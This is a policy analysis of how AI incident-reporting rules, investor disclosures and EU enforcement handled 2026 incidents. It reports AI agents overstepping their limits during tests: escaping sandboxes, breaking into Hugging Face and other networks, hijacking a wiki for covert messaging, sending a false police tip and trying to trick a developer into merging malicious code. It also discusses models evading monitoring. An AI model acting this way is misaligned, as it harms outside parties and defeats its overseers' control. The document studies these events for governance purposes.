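Under the reporting practices described in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the company first meets its legal duties, including any duty to report a cybersecurity incident. It then voluntarily shares information about control incidents and near misses with CAISSI and the NSA's AI security center, explaining what the agent did without permission and why. It also notifies everyone whose systems the agent compromised, even if those systems were only a route to another target. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the company should publish details, where appropriate, "as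 early as feasible", a phrase that leaves the timing to the company.

The guidance is stricter about evidence. Developers should preserve the model weights, intermediate versions and testing environments as far as an investigation needs them. They should keep time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs of the agent's reasoning and actions, including actions its safeguards blocked. People should verify the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them. Using a different family matters in a deception case because the original model may deceive the company again when asked to explain the incident.

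A National Law Review contributor predicts that courts, insurers and business partners will come to treat these practices as a benchmark for reasonable conduct. If so, a developer that ignores them could lose a lawsuit as a result, even if no regulator requires them.

Companies and researchers disagree about how to handle near misses. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry group, argues that reporting rules need clearly scoped definitions and that voluntary channels are generally better for near misses and other early warnings. A mandatory system could make the few serious cases hard to find among thousands of harmless anomalies. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes near misses in its working definition of an incident, in line with safety research in other fields. However, it acknowledges that no consensus definition existed and that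 its own may not be practical as it stands.

Incident reports should arguably cover near misses, because a near miss can reveal the same flaw as a disaster while doing much less harm. If reporting is voluntary, though, companies have the most reason to withhold the most embarrassing near misses. A limited duty might work better than requiring reports of every near miss or of none. Developers could report individually the few near misses in which a model defeated a major safeguard and send only totals for the rest.

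### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill on June 25, 2026 that would make federal reporting a legal duty, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The Commerce Department would designate the models it covers by their capabilities rather than their training compute. Developers would have seven days to report dangerous activity after discovering it, and would supplement their reports as they learned more. They would have to report attempts to evade oversight or resist shutdown, theft of or unauthorized access to model weights, and several dangerous capabilities, according to the announcement in the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*.

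The bill is unusual because it includes capabilities, so a test result could be reportable even though nothing had gone wrong. Examples include evidence that a model could enable attacks on critical infrastructure, or that it could accelerate the development of more powerful AI by itself. If the bill had been law and Commerce had designated GPT-6.2, OpenAI might have had seven days to report the model's Critical rating for cybersecurity. Under the state laws, that finding goes in a transparency report due at release, which may be months after the test.

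For the most serious reports, Commerce would have 48 hours to notify congressional leaders and the chairs of relevant committees. Neither California nor New York sets a time limit for its officials to forward a report.

The next table applies the definitions to five invented events. The federal guidance sets no fixed deadline, so its column shows only whether the event would be a control incident.

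| Event | California and New York | EU Code | Federal guidance | Moran's bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the weights and injures nobody | No | Yes, 5 days | No | Yes, 7 days |
| A model deceives its developer's monitoring and does no damage | Yes, if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | No | Yes, if significant | Yes, 7 days |
| A test agent openly breaks into another company's network without instructions | No | Yes, 5 days, if the breach is serious | Yes | Probably, 7 days |
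| A user dies after a chatbot encourages self-harm | Probably not | Yes, 10 days, if a link is reasonably likely | Probably not | Probably not |
| A test shows that a model can attack power grids | No | No | No | Yes, 7 days |

No event in the table is reportable everywhere. If a company told its staff to escalate only events that meet the state definition, it could miss the theft, the intrusion, the death and the dangerous test result, each of which could be reportable under the Code or Moran's bill.

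Under Moran's bill, the report in the worked example would be due on March 27, a week after discovery. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill.

### Federal reports in place of state reports

New York can accept a federal incident report in place of a state one once its office has adopted a regulation designating the federal standard. The standard must be substantially equivalent to New York's incident-reporting rules or stricter, and it must be intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. A developer that chooses to follow the federal standard must send New York a copy of each required federal report at the same time as it files with the federal authorities. If the federal standard later becomes too weak, the office must revoke the designation.

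The arrangement covers only incident reports. A large developer that used it would still have to send New York its disclosure statement and its summaries of risk from internal use.

Moran's bill shows how hard equivalence could be to judge. Its definition is broader than New York's in most respects, but its seven-day deadline is more than twice as long as New York's 72 hours, so New York could reasonably refuse to designate it. California, which has a similar provision, could more easily accept it, because seven days is less than half of California's 15. A developer might then file federally to satisfy California and still have to send New York a separate report four days earlier. The bill would also apply only to models that Commerce had designated, which might not include every frontier model under the state laws.

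The October guidance is a less likely candidate for designation because sharing information voluntarily, with no fixed deadline, is hard to describe as equivalent to a 72-hour duty. New York's law does allow the office to designate a guidance document, which would make voluntary practices enforceable against a developer that chose to follow them.

Congress could instead displace the state rules. The FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23, 2026, would require developers of frontier models to report safety incidents to the federal government, among other duties. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the office of Lori Trahan, the bill's co-author, said the bill would federalize the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Her co-author Jay Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined package could be ready for a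 House vote in December. If Congress passed the bill in that form, the federal deadline could become the only American one, and a limit as long as Moran's would give developers more time than New York does now.

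## How the reporting rules handled the incidents of 2026

Between May and August 2026, AI models repeatedly acted on outside computer systems during evaluations without being instructed to. California's law and the EU's duties were already in force, so these incidents were the first real test of their definitions and deadlines. New York's law doesn't take effect until January 2027, but we can use the dates of the incidents to work out how its 72-hour limit would have applied.

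### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI models taking a hacking test left their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees a model exchanging messages through an improvised channel, and some forbidden internet access |
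| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security investigation after an outage, but does not recognize the wider problem |
| July 8 | Models regain internet access |
| July 11 | Models break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face publicly discloses the break-in |
| July 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to suspicious activity on its own systems |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face |
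| July 21 | OpenAI publicly discloses its models' involvement |
| By July 23 | OpenAI notifies the European Commission |

The exact date of the EU notice is not public. A Commission spokesman confirmed on July 23 that the notice had arrived but declined to give details, according to EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in publicly three days before an alert led OpenAI to discover it. Hugging Face had also told law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox* explains that a victim has the same duties to report a data breach whether the attacker is a person or an AI agent. But the frontier AI laws make the developer responsible for reporting, and Hugging Face couldn't identify the model. For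 four days, neither company knew that OpenAI's model had done it.

OpenAI acted quickly once it made the connection on July 20. If all the rules had applied, its report would have been due in New York on July 23 and in California on August 4. The Code's five-day limit for a serious cybersecurity breach would have ended on July 25, so the notice to the Commission met that limit.

The late-May observations are harder to excuse. They came about six weeks before the break-in, and OpenAI writes that the leaders who handled the July 5 outage did not know about the models' message board. At that stage the event was a near miss at most, so no reporting deadline applied. A duty to report near misses might have led someone at OpenAI to record what the team had seen and pass it to people who could act on it.

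### Why California's threshold was not met

California said the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). That is unsurprising, because the break-in caused no known injury and the harm was far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe.

The only category that might have fitted is deception of the developer. The exemption for tests designed to elicit deception would not clearly have applied, because the test measured hacking. OpenAI's models got around its controls, but that is not necessarily deception. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, draws on a talk by OpenAI staff and concludes that concealment was not the main problem. The models seem to have acknowledged in some of their written reasoning that their actions were illegitimate, and OpenAI's monitoring didn't catch this in time.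 A regulator could still have argued that the models deceived OpenAI's security systems, but it would also have had to show materially increased catastrophic risk.

Cal OES might instead have learned about the incident from a quarterly summary, if OpenAI assessed what the break-in implied about catastrophic risk from internal use. That summary could have arrived as late as the end of September. It would be confidential, so the public can't tell whether Cal OES received one.

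### The disputed EU duty

OpenAI told the Commission about the break-in, but it is unclear whether it had to. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Küsters argues that the exemption covered this test, and that the duty to report serious incidents applies only to providers of models already on the market. On that view, there was no clear channel for reporting the incident to the AI Office. The facts partly support him, because OpenAI (2026) describes the more capable of the two models as an internal research prototype it never intended to release. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers also read the exemption as covering testing, and that the AI Office later demanded more information from OpenAI and Anthropic.

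In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Herbosch and Hannes Bastians (2026) argue, to the contrary, that this incident was reportable, though future ones may not be. One reason to agree is that the second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a commercial product. DIGITAL SME, a European association of small technology companies, points out that the model was available in Europe, so its provider had to report serious incidents.

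GPT-5.6 Sol had the smaller role. OpenAI writes that the prototype carried out the main break-in, while GPT-5.6 Sol repeated one of the prototype's methods and copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. The restricted rollout of GPT-5.6 also ended only around July 10, a day before the break-in. The argument for a duty to report therefore depends on treating a model as on the market even when its developer is running it internally with weaker safeguards.

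The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use, including tests like OpenAI's, might itself count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that case-by-case assessment was "not enough for legal certainty". The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but it is unclear whether that includes tests of a model that was supposed to stay in an isolated environment.

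Herbosch's position on the Hugging Face case seems stronger, because a model sold in Europe took part in a serious breach. But it makes the duty to report depend on whether such a model happened to be involved. If the prototype had acted alone and done the same damage, OpenAI could have made a much better case for not reporting it.

### A wiki report and a missing RubyGems report

Two less serious events suggest that OpenAI had no obvious rule for deciding which incidents to report. In the spring, its agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. On September 7, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report on the incident (Reuters, *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*). A spokesman would not say when the report had arrived, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI filed it "without undue delay" (The Next Web,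 *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*).

OpenAI may not have been required to file that report. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, notes that nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and there was no obvious breach of fundamental rights. But OpenAI had just said that its disclosure practices needed to expand, so interpreting the duty narrowly would have looked bad.

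The other event involved RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Independent researchers reported in September that OpenAI agents had targeted it in May. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it couldn't confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI had filed no formal incident report about the event as of September 18. If the agents tried to exploit a flaw and failed, the event was probably a near miss, which has no reporting deadline.

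Euractiv also writes that OpenAI did not report the wiki takeover. That conflicts with the Reuters story, which is more convincing on this point because it cites confirmation from the Commission.

### Anthropic's false tip and the discovery clock

Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The next day, The Financial Express reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had briefed the Commission. Anthropic disclosed more cases in October. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two involving government bodies. A model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website between May and August, and in July a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

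Anthropic's tip to the police is the clearest test of a reporting deadline that starts at discovery. Anthropic detected the incident in late September and notified the police in early October. The police criticized the delay of roughly two months.

Suppose the model sent the tip on July 18, Anthropic discovered it on September 25, and the event was reportable in both states.

| | California | New York |
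|---|---|---|
| Days from tip to discovery | 69 | 69 |
| Days allowed after discovery | 15 | 3 |
| Report due | October 10 | September 28 |
| Total days from tip to deadline | 84 | 72 |

New York's time limit for reporting is a fifth as long as California's, but on these dates a report there would arrive only 12 days sooner. In both states, a company could take more than two months to notice the tip and still file on time.

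Neither state's law would have required a report, because the tip caused no known injury and the model did not deceive Anthropic in a way that clearly raised the risk of a catastrophe. The tip would probably have counted as a control incident under the voluntary federal guidance, but that guidance did not yet exist.

Since a company can't report what it hasn't noticed, the better remedy is a duty to look for incidents. For example, a law could require developers to review the logs of high-risk tests within a week, and to state in each report when the incident happened and when they discovered it. New York's form includes the date of the incident but not the date of discovery, so the state won't be able to tell slow detection from slow reporting.

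The recipients also had evidence. The police had the tip from July, and the State Department had the visa forms, but neither had an obvious reason to suspect that an AI model was involved. If agents had to identify themselves when they contacted outsiders, a recipient could have told the developer long before the developer's own staff found the problem. Such a rule would not help with an agent that hid its identity.

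### An evaluator's report

Another set of incidents came to light through an evaluator's report on its own tests. AISI, the UK government's testing institute, tested models' hacking abilities from July 25 to 28 and published an incident report on August 4. In 10 of its 122 test runs, or about 8%, agents took 19 actions that AISI had not authorized, according to Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to trick a developer into approving malicious code for a real open-source project.

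These were hacking tests, and AISI had switched off GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards, so the rate does not apply to ordinary use. The split between the two companies is also weak evidence of which model is safer without the number of runs for each.

AISI was much faster than the developers. Its security team noticed suspicious traffic leaving the network and contained the incident within about an hour, and AISI published its report a week after the tests ended. It had some advantages, since the tests lasted only four days and ran on a network it was monitoring. As a government body, it also had less reason than a developer to fear the commercial effects of bad publicity.

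The California, New York and EU rules don't require evaluators to report such events, because the duties fall on developers. The states' deception category wouldn't have applied either, since the agent's target was a stranger and not the model's developer. An evaluator can send Cal OES a report, as any member of the public can. Private evaluators may find that harder than AISI did if their contracts limit what they can disclose.

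### GovAI's seven recommendations

In September, the AI governance think tank GovAI argued that current rules do not reliably reveal incidents or ensure that other developers learn from them. Its paper, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by Zaheed Kara, makes seven recommendations, paired here with events from 2026 that illustrate the problem.

| Recommendation | Illustration |
|---|---|
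| Require reports of near misses | An OpenAI team saw warning signs in late May |
| Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use | The Hugging Face break-in began in an internal test |
| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious events | Outside researchers examined the break-in by arrangement with OpenAI |
| Make it easier to trace an agent's actions to their source | Hugging Face could not tell whose model had attacked it |
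| Specify which data developers must preserve | Anthropic found its model's July tip only in late September |
| Pilot safe harbors for candid, early reports | OpenAI filed no formal EU report on RubyGems |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons | Models regained internet access on July 8, after OpenAI had tried to fix the problem |

The first two recommendations would do the most to change what regulators hear about, but California would need to adopt both. A duty to report near misses would not have covered the late-May warning signs if it excluded internal tests, and a duty that included internal tests would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in if it required physical injury.

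A first report can leave out the most useful lessons, so better investigations are important. GovAI says the voluntary investigations of the Hugging Face incident produced concrete findings, but their limited scope left important questions open. The EU rules do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers. Küsters points to aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as on certified ones. In the short term, he wants the Commission to clarify, for example through the Code, how providers should report incidents that happen before a model goes on the market.

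### Attempts to amend SB 53

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that on August 21 OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, became the first major AI company to ask for a stricter version. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout development to keep models from getting around a company's internal controls.

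The proposal defines a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information, according to the wording quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The Hugging Face break-in would clearly qualify, and the word "could" would bring in some near misses. The false police tip would not qualify, because the model didn't need to break into anything to send it. The visa applications probably wouldn't qualify either.

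Mandatory monitoring would address the long delays before developers discover incidents, which a shorter reporting deadline can't do. But the published wording covers monitoring and does not explicitly mention reporting. If the legislature adopted only the monitoring requirement, a developer might find an incident sooner and still not have to tell the state.

According to Pho, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the stricter SB 1047, says Governor Newsom made a mistake by vetoing SB 1047 and signing the narrower law. Legislators share some of the responsibility for what went wrong, because they limited several of SB 53's incident categories to actual harm before they passed it.

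California does not appear to have amended SB 53 since. OpenAI made its request ten days before the legislature's August 31 deadline for passing bills in 2026, so any change would probably have to wait until 2027. The Department of Technology's advice, due by January 1, may not help, because it doesn't have to cover the definition of an incident.

U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, within days of the break-in, and cited the incident in support of the bill. Buie-Moltz (2026), in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, writes that the bill would require developers of certain powerful systems to keep the ability to slow or shut them down, and would give federal officials emergency authority to intervene.

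### Overreporting and legal exposure

Wider reporting duties could produce more reports than regulators can use. BSA (2025), a software industry group, urged the Commission to keep incident reporting focused on serious harms. BSA has an interest in a narrow rule because its members would have to file the reports, but the concern is reasonable. Küsters notes that when a warning sign appears across millions of test runs, a company has little idea which runs need attention. A regulator that received all of those warnings would have the same problem.

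A rule could instead require individual reports when a model acts without permission on a system outside the company. That would have covered the Hugging Face break-in, the wiki takeover, the visa applications and the false tip, without requiring a report for every shortcut a model takes in training. It might have missed the late-May warning signs, which were mostly inside OpenAI's systems, so regulators would still need some information about internal events.

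Legal exposure is a harder problem. A candid report explains what failed, what engineers knew and when, and Hoefer points out that this is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Timothy Laseter, a business professor whom Buie-Moltz interviewed, fears that companies will hide vulnerabilities if a report automatically leads to punishment or an unwarranted shutdown. The federal bills give developers some reason to share that fear, because if Congress passed both of Moran's bills, a company might have to report a dangerous event within seven days to a government with new emergency powers to shut its model down.

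But weak rules didn't produce prompt disclosure in 2026 either. California required no report of the Hugging Face break-in, and the public first heard about it from the victim. Outside researchers revealed the RubyGems episode. Chris Parker, another professor whom Buie-Moltz interviewed, compares the problem to product recalls, where companies may know about a defect that neither customers nor regulators can see. Recall systems combine voluntary action with government intervention, which suggests that developers need both protection for reporting incidents and a penalty for concealing them.

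GovAI has proposed piloting safe harbors to provide that protection. A safe harbor could go further than the EU Code's assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, by barring the regulator from basing a penalty on a prompt and complete report. It would need limits, or a developer could test models recklessly and escape punishment by reporting the incident quickly. Victims should also keep their right to sue, so a safe harbor would remove only part of a developer's legal risk.

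The rule would also have to define "prompt". Regulators might reasonably deny protection to a company that comes forward only after someone else has exposed the incident. OpenAI would be a difficult case because it disclosed its role five days after Hugging Face announced the break-in, but only one day after learning that its models were responsible.

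## What developers disclose to investors

Only a state attorney general can sue a developer for breaking the California or New York reporting rules. A developer that sells shares to the public must also make disclosures to the buyers, who can sue it themselves and may claim billions of dollars.

### The registration statement and the reports that follow it

A company that wants to sell shares to the US public for the first time files a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Most of the form is a prospectus, the document that buyers receive. It describes the business, presents audited accounts and lists risk factors, the main reasons the shares could be a bad purchase. A fact about a model belongs in the prospectus if it is material, meaning there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important.

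Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the registration statement contained a material falsehood or a misleading omission when it took effect. They don't have to prove the company meant to deceive them. They can also sue the directors and the banks that sold the shares, who can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care.

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). If a false statement about model safety came to light and the price fell to $60 as a result, buyers could claim up to $23 a share, or about $22.5 billion in total. By comparison, the maximum penalty under SB 53 for a false statement about catastrophic risk is $1 million. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by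 Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

After the listing, the company files regular reports and also has to report certain events.

| Filing | Usual deadline for a newly listed company | What it could reveal about models |
|---|---|---|
| Registration statement (Form S-1) | Before the first public sale of shares | Risk factors, safety policy and past incidents |
| Annual report (Form 10-K) | 90 days after the financial year ends | A complete new set of risk factors, and how the company manages cybersecurity |
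| Quarterly report (Form 10-Q) | 45 days after each of the first three quarters | Material changes to the risk factors |
| Current report (Form 8-K) on a cybersecurity incident | Four business days after the company judges the incident material | The incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the company |

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, so its first annual report should be due by March 31, 2027. Investors who sue over that report will generally have to prove that the company knew a statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, which makes such a suit harder to win than one over the registration statement.

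### Cybersecurity incidents in four business days

After discovering an incident, a company must decide without unreasonable delay whether it is material, so it can't postpone the report indefinitely. Suppose a developer discovers on Monday, March 1, 2027 that a spy has copied its model weights, and concludes on Friday that the theft is material. Its report to investors would be due on Thursday, March 11. Under the EU Code, it would have had to tell the AI Office by March 6.

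The AI Office's copy is confidential, so the investor report might be the public's only official notice that the weights had been stolen. The US attorney general can delay the report's publication if disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

The rule is poorly suited to attacks by a developer's own models. It covers unauthorized events on or through a company's systems that put those systems, or the information on them, at risk. If OpenAI had been a listed company in July, the Hugging Face break-in would have been hard to classify, since the models escaped from a test environment at OpenAI but did most of their damage elsewhere. Even if the rule covered the break-in, OpenAI would have had to report it only if it judged the incident material to its investors. The false tip that Anthropic's model sent to the Philadelphia police would almost certainly fall outside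 the rule, because it put none of Anthropic's systems or data at risk.

### What Anthropic told investors about its models

Anthropic announced on June 1, 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement. It amended the draft five times before filing publicly on October 26, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. During confidential review, SEC staff can ask a company to support its claims or say more about its risks. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains that a company must make the registration statement and its drafts public at least 15 days before starting its road show, the round of presentations to investors. Anthropic launched its road show on November 10, exactly 15 days after the public filing.

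Journalists had seen a draft of Anthropic's IPO filing by late September. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that about 80 of the draft's 261 main pages covered risk factors and 48 described the business. The risk factors filled about 94 pages in the public version.

In the draft, Anthropic wrote that models' potential awareness of testing was "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", and that it might discover some capabilities only after a released model had caused a serious incident. According to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*, the company said in the public filing that it had to decide when a model had been tested enough to release, but could not guarantee that its safeguards were adequate or that it would restrict the right capabilities. These warnings apply to every model the company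 makes. A model's system card gives more information about how that particular model performed.

Anthropic cited its recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of how autonomous AI can produce unintended results, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. In its summary of risk factors, Anthropic wrote that its models "may behave in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways", as quoted in International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

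Anthropic had described the incidents more mildly to Congress. According to criticisms by Nathan Calvin that thezvi reproduces, the company attributed them to a misconfiguration and not to "misaligned goals" in a letter that it later walked back. The wording for investors sounds more candid, but "may" doesn't commit Anthropic to any view of their cause.

The filing is more useful on insurance, a subject rarely found in safety reports. Anthropic told investors that the damage from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what any single insurer, and possibly the whole insurance industry, could cover. This matters to potential victims as well as shareholders, because a company without enough insurance might be unable to compensate victims.

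Anthropic's voluntary disclosure on safety spending, by contrast, was more specific than the draft prospectus, in which Wang and Soni found no figure for safety research. Earlier in September, the company had said that safety work received about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July.

Press coverage of Anthropic's S-1 focused on its warnings about existential risk. But after reading the public version closely, thezvi writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated aligning its models as a mostly routine problem, and was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" to sound like a normal company.

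### The November 10 amendment

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration in AI progress. The threshold is a doubling of the company's baseline rate of progress that is plausibly attributable to AI, according to ENTER.CO's *Anthropic*. It applies whether the company observes the acceleration or only expects it. Anthropic's public statements about its pace changed considerably in three months.

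| Date in 2026 | Document | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|---|
| August 14 | Voluntary risk report | AI assistance had not yet doubled the pace of its research |
| October 26 | Registration statement | Using AI in research might make capabilities advance faster than safety measures |
| November 2 | Amendment | It might meet the threshold imminently, judging by internal estimates and expected models |
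| November 10 | Amendment | It should treat the threshold as already met |

The October warning, quoted in Arizona Daily Star's *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*, could apply to any company that uses AI in its research. Anthropic revealed more in the November 2 amendment, admitting that it had previously failed to notice or appreciate a significant acceleration until after it happened. It also said it had not identified any current model as having crossed the threshold, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

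Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* explains that the November 10 amendment still relied on expectations about future models. The amendment therefore doesn't contradict the August claim, which was only about acceleration so far. But someone who had read only the August report would probably not have expected Anthropic to declare the threshold met 88 days later.

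Legal liability may have prompted the clearer statement, since Anthropic was about to use the document to sell shares. Anthropic may also have been responding to METR's study, which had come out five days earlier, or following through on its earlier promise of its own analysis. Another possibility is that SEC staff asked about the earlier wording. The SEC normally waits at least 20 business days after a registration statement takes effect before publishing its correspondence with the company, so any letters about it could appear from mid-December.

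Meeting the threshold doesn't require Anthropic to stop training models. ENTER.CO, citing Gizmodo's reading of the policy, reports that the company must explore ambitious and possibly unconventional ways to reach unprecedented levels of safety, and keep all its internal activities under oversight. Anthropic also told investors that it did not currently expect to be able to safely let Claude design future frontier models without meaningful human oversight.

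Yet accelerating AI research is also central to Anthropic's business plan. Thezvi reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its models help build better ones, and that it won't slow down alone. This didn't deter buyers, who paid $83 a share, above the $70 to $78 range Anthropic had set on the day of the amendment. The shares then opened at $111.50. Many other things affected the price, but an investor could reasonably treat faster AI research as good news for the company even if it increased the danger to everyone else.

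### SpaceX, OpenAI and companies already listed

SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, listed about five months before Anthropic. Khaleej Times calls Anthropic the first frontier AI company to go public, which is true only if SpaceX doesn't count as one because of its rocket and satellite businesses. Risk factors take up about 38 of the 277 main pages (14%) in SpaceX's prospectus, compared with 31% in Anthropic's draft.

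Page counts are a crude measure of candor. A dangerous model could threaten almost all of Anthropic's revenue but only part of SpaceX's. It could also threaten only part of the revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet, which has filed securities reports for years. If Google and Anthropic had identical safety failures, Anthropic might have to disclose its failure to investors, while Alphabet could reasonably judge Google's immaterial.

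OpenAI also submitted a confidential draft in June, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, signaled in September that it would not go ahead with a listing amid mounting safety risks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). OpenAI is now reportedly considering a listing in 2027. For now, the public has no equivalent of Anthropic's prospectus for OpenAI. A private company can raise billions of dollars from professional investors and file only a short notice with the SEC that contains no risk factors.

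### Are legally binding warnings more reliable?

The State of AI, a commentary site, argues that talking about existential risk used to have little downside for Anthropic and helped it stand out as the safety-conscious developer. In a prospectus, the company makes such statements to people deciding whether to buy its shares and is legally liable for them, so they should carry more weight.

This argument is convincing for specific facts. Anthropic had little commercial reason to admit that it had missed an earlier acceleration, but omitting this could have helped a future plaintiff. Courts have also limited companies' ability to describe past events as hypothetical risks. In 2023, a federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook over risk factors that presented the misuse of users' data as merely possible, when the company allegedly knew it had already happened.

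General warnings are much weaker evidence. Investors may sue over a risk that a company left out, but are unlikely to sue over a warning about something that never happens. Lawyers therefore have good reason to include every risk they can think of, and readers can't tell from a long list which dangers the company considers likely.

The legal test also depends on what matters to investors. A danger to all of humanity gives an investor little reason to choose one investment over another. Thezvi points out that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if its models killed everyone. At the other extreme, if a model submits 20 incomplete visa applications, the incident may reveal a serious control problem without costing the developer enough to matter to shareholders.

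Listing could also change Anthropic's voluntary reports. Investors can sue over misleading statements in a system card or risk report, as well as in SEC filings, if they can show that the company acted knowingly or recklessly and that the statement caused their losses. That gives Anthropic a stronger reason to be accurate, but also a reason to publish less, and it might make the company more reluctant to correct itself in public. When METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, it expected the company to revise the public version. Now that Anthropic is listed, a shareholder could cite such a revision as evidence that the original was misleading.

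## How regulators and auditors check the filings

Regulators can question a safety filing much sooner than investors, who usually test a company's statements in court after losing money. Some regulators have far better means of checking filings than others. The European Commission can demand documents and test the model. California's attorney general can sue over a false or missing filing, but SB 53 gives the state no right to test anything. The White House has persuaded developers to hire their own auditors.

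### From dialogue to fine in the EU

The AI Office collected filings for a year after the EU's duties began to apply, but it could not enforce those duties until its enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026. Mondaq links most of these powers to specific articles of the AI Act, and the power to require changes to a model comes from Article 93.

| Step | Article | What the Commission can do | Main limit |
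|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 89 | Watch how providers comply, and take complaints from companies that build on their models | A complaint doesn't establish a breach |
| Request for information | 91 | Demand documentation and anything else it needs to assess compliance | The request must give its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of fines |
| Model evaluation | 92 | Test the model through its interface or other technical means, if necessary with outside experts | The provider's information must be insufficient, or the model must call for an investigation of systemic risk |
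| Required measures | 93 | Order the provider to comply or reduce risks, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Risk-reduction orders need an evaluation that raised serious, substantiated concern |
| Fine | 101 | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The breach must be intentional or negligent, and the provider must get a hearing first |

The AI Office prefers to talk informally with the provider before taking any of these steps. It expects these "technical compliance dialogues" to continue now that it has formal powers, according to WSGR Data Advisor. The Act sets no fine for providers that are unhelpful in them.

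Suppose Larkspur, the invented company in the 2027 calendar, sends the AI Office a Model Report in which Model A scores zero on a hacking test. In the five sample answers, the model refuses every task, so the score doesn't measure its hacking ability. Staff could first raise this in a dialogue. If Larkspur stalled, the Commission could request the complete test logs under Article 91. If the logs still left the model's ability unclear, the Commission could test Model A itself under Article 92. If it found that the model could break into well-defended networks, it might then have grounds to order Larkspur to strengthen the model's safeguards. Larkspur could offer commitments at that stage, and the Commission could make them binding and close the case.

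The Commission can open an evaluation after an alert from its scientific panel without first sending a request. It can also fine a provider for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer even if the model turns out to be safe.

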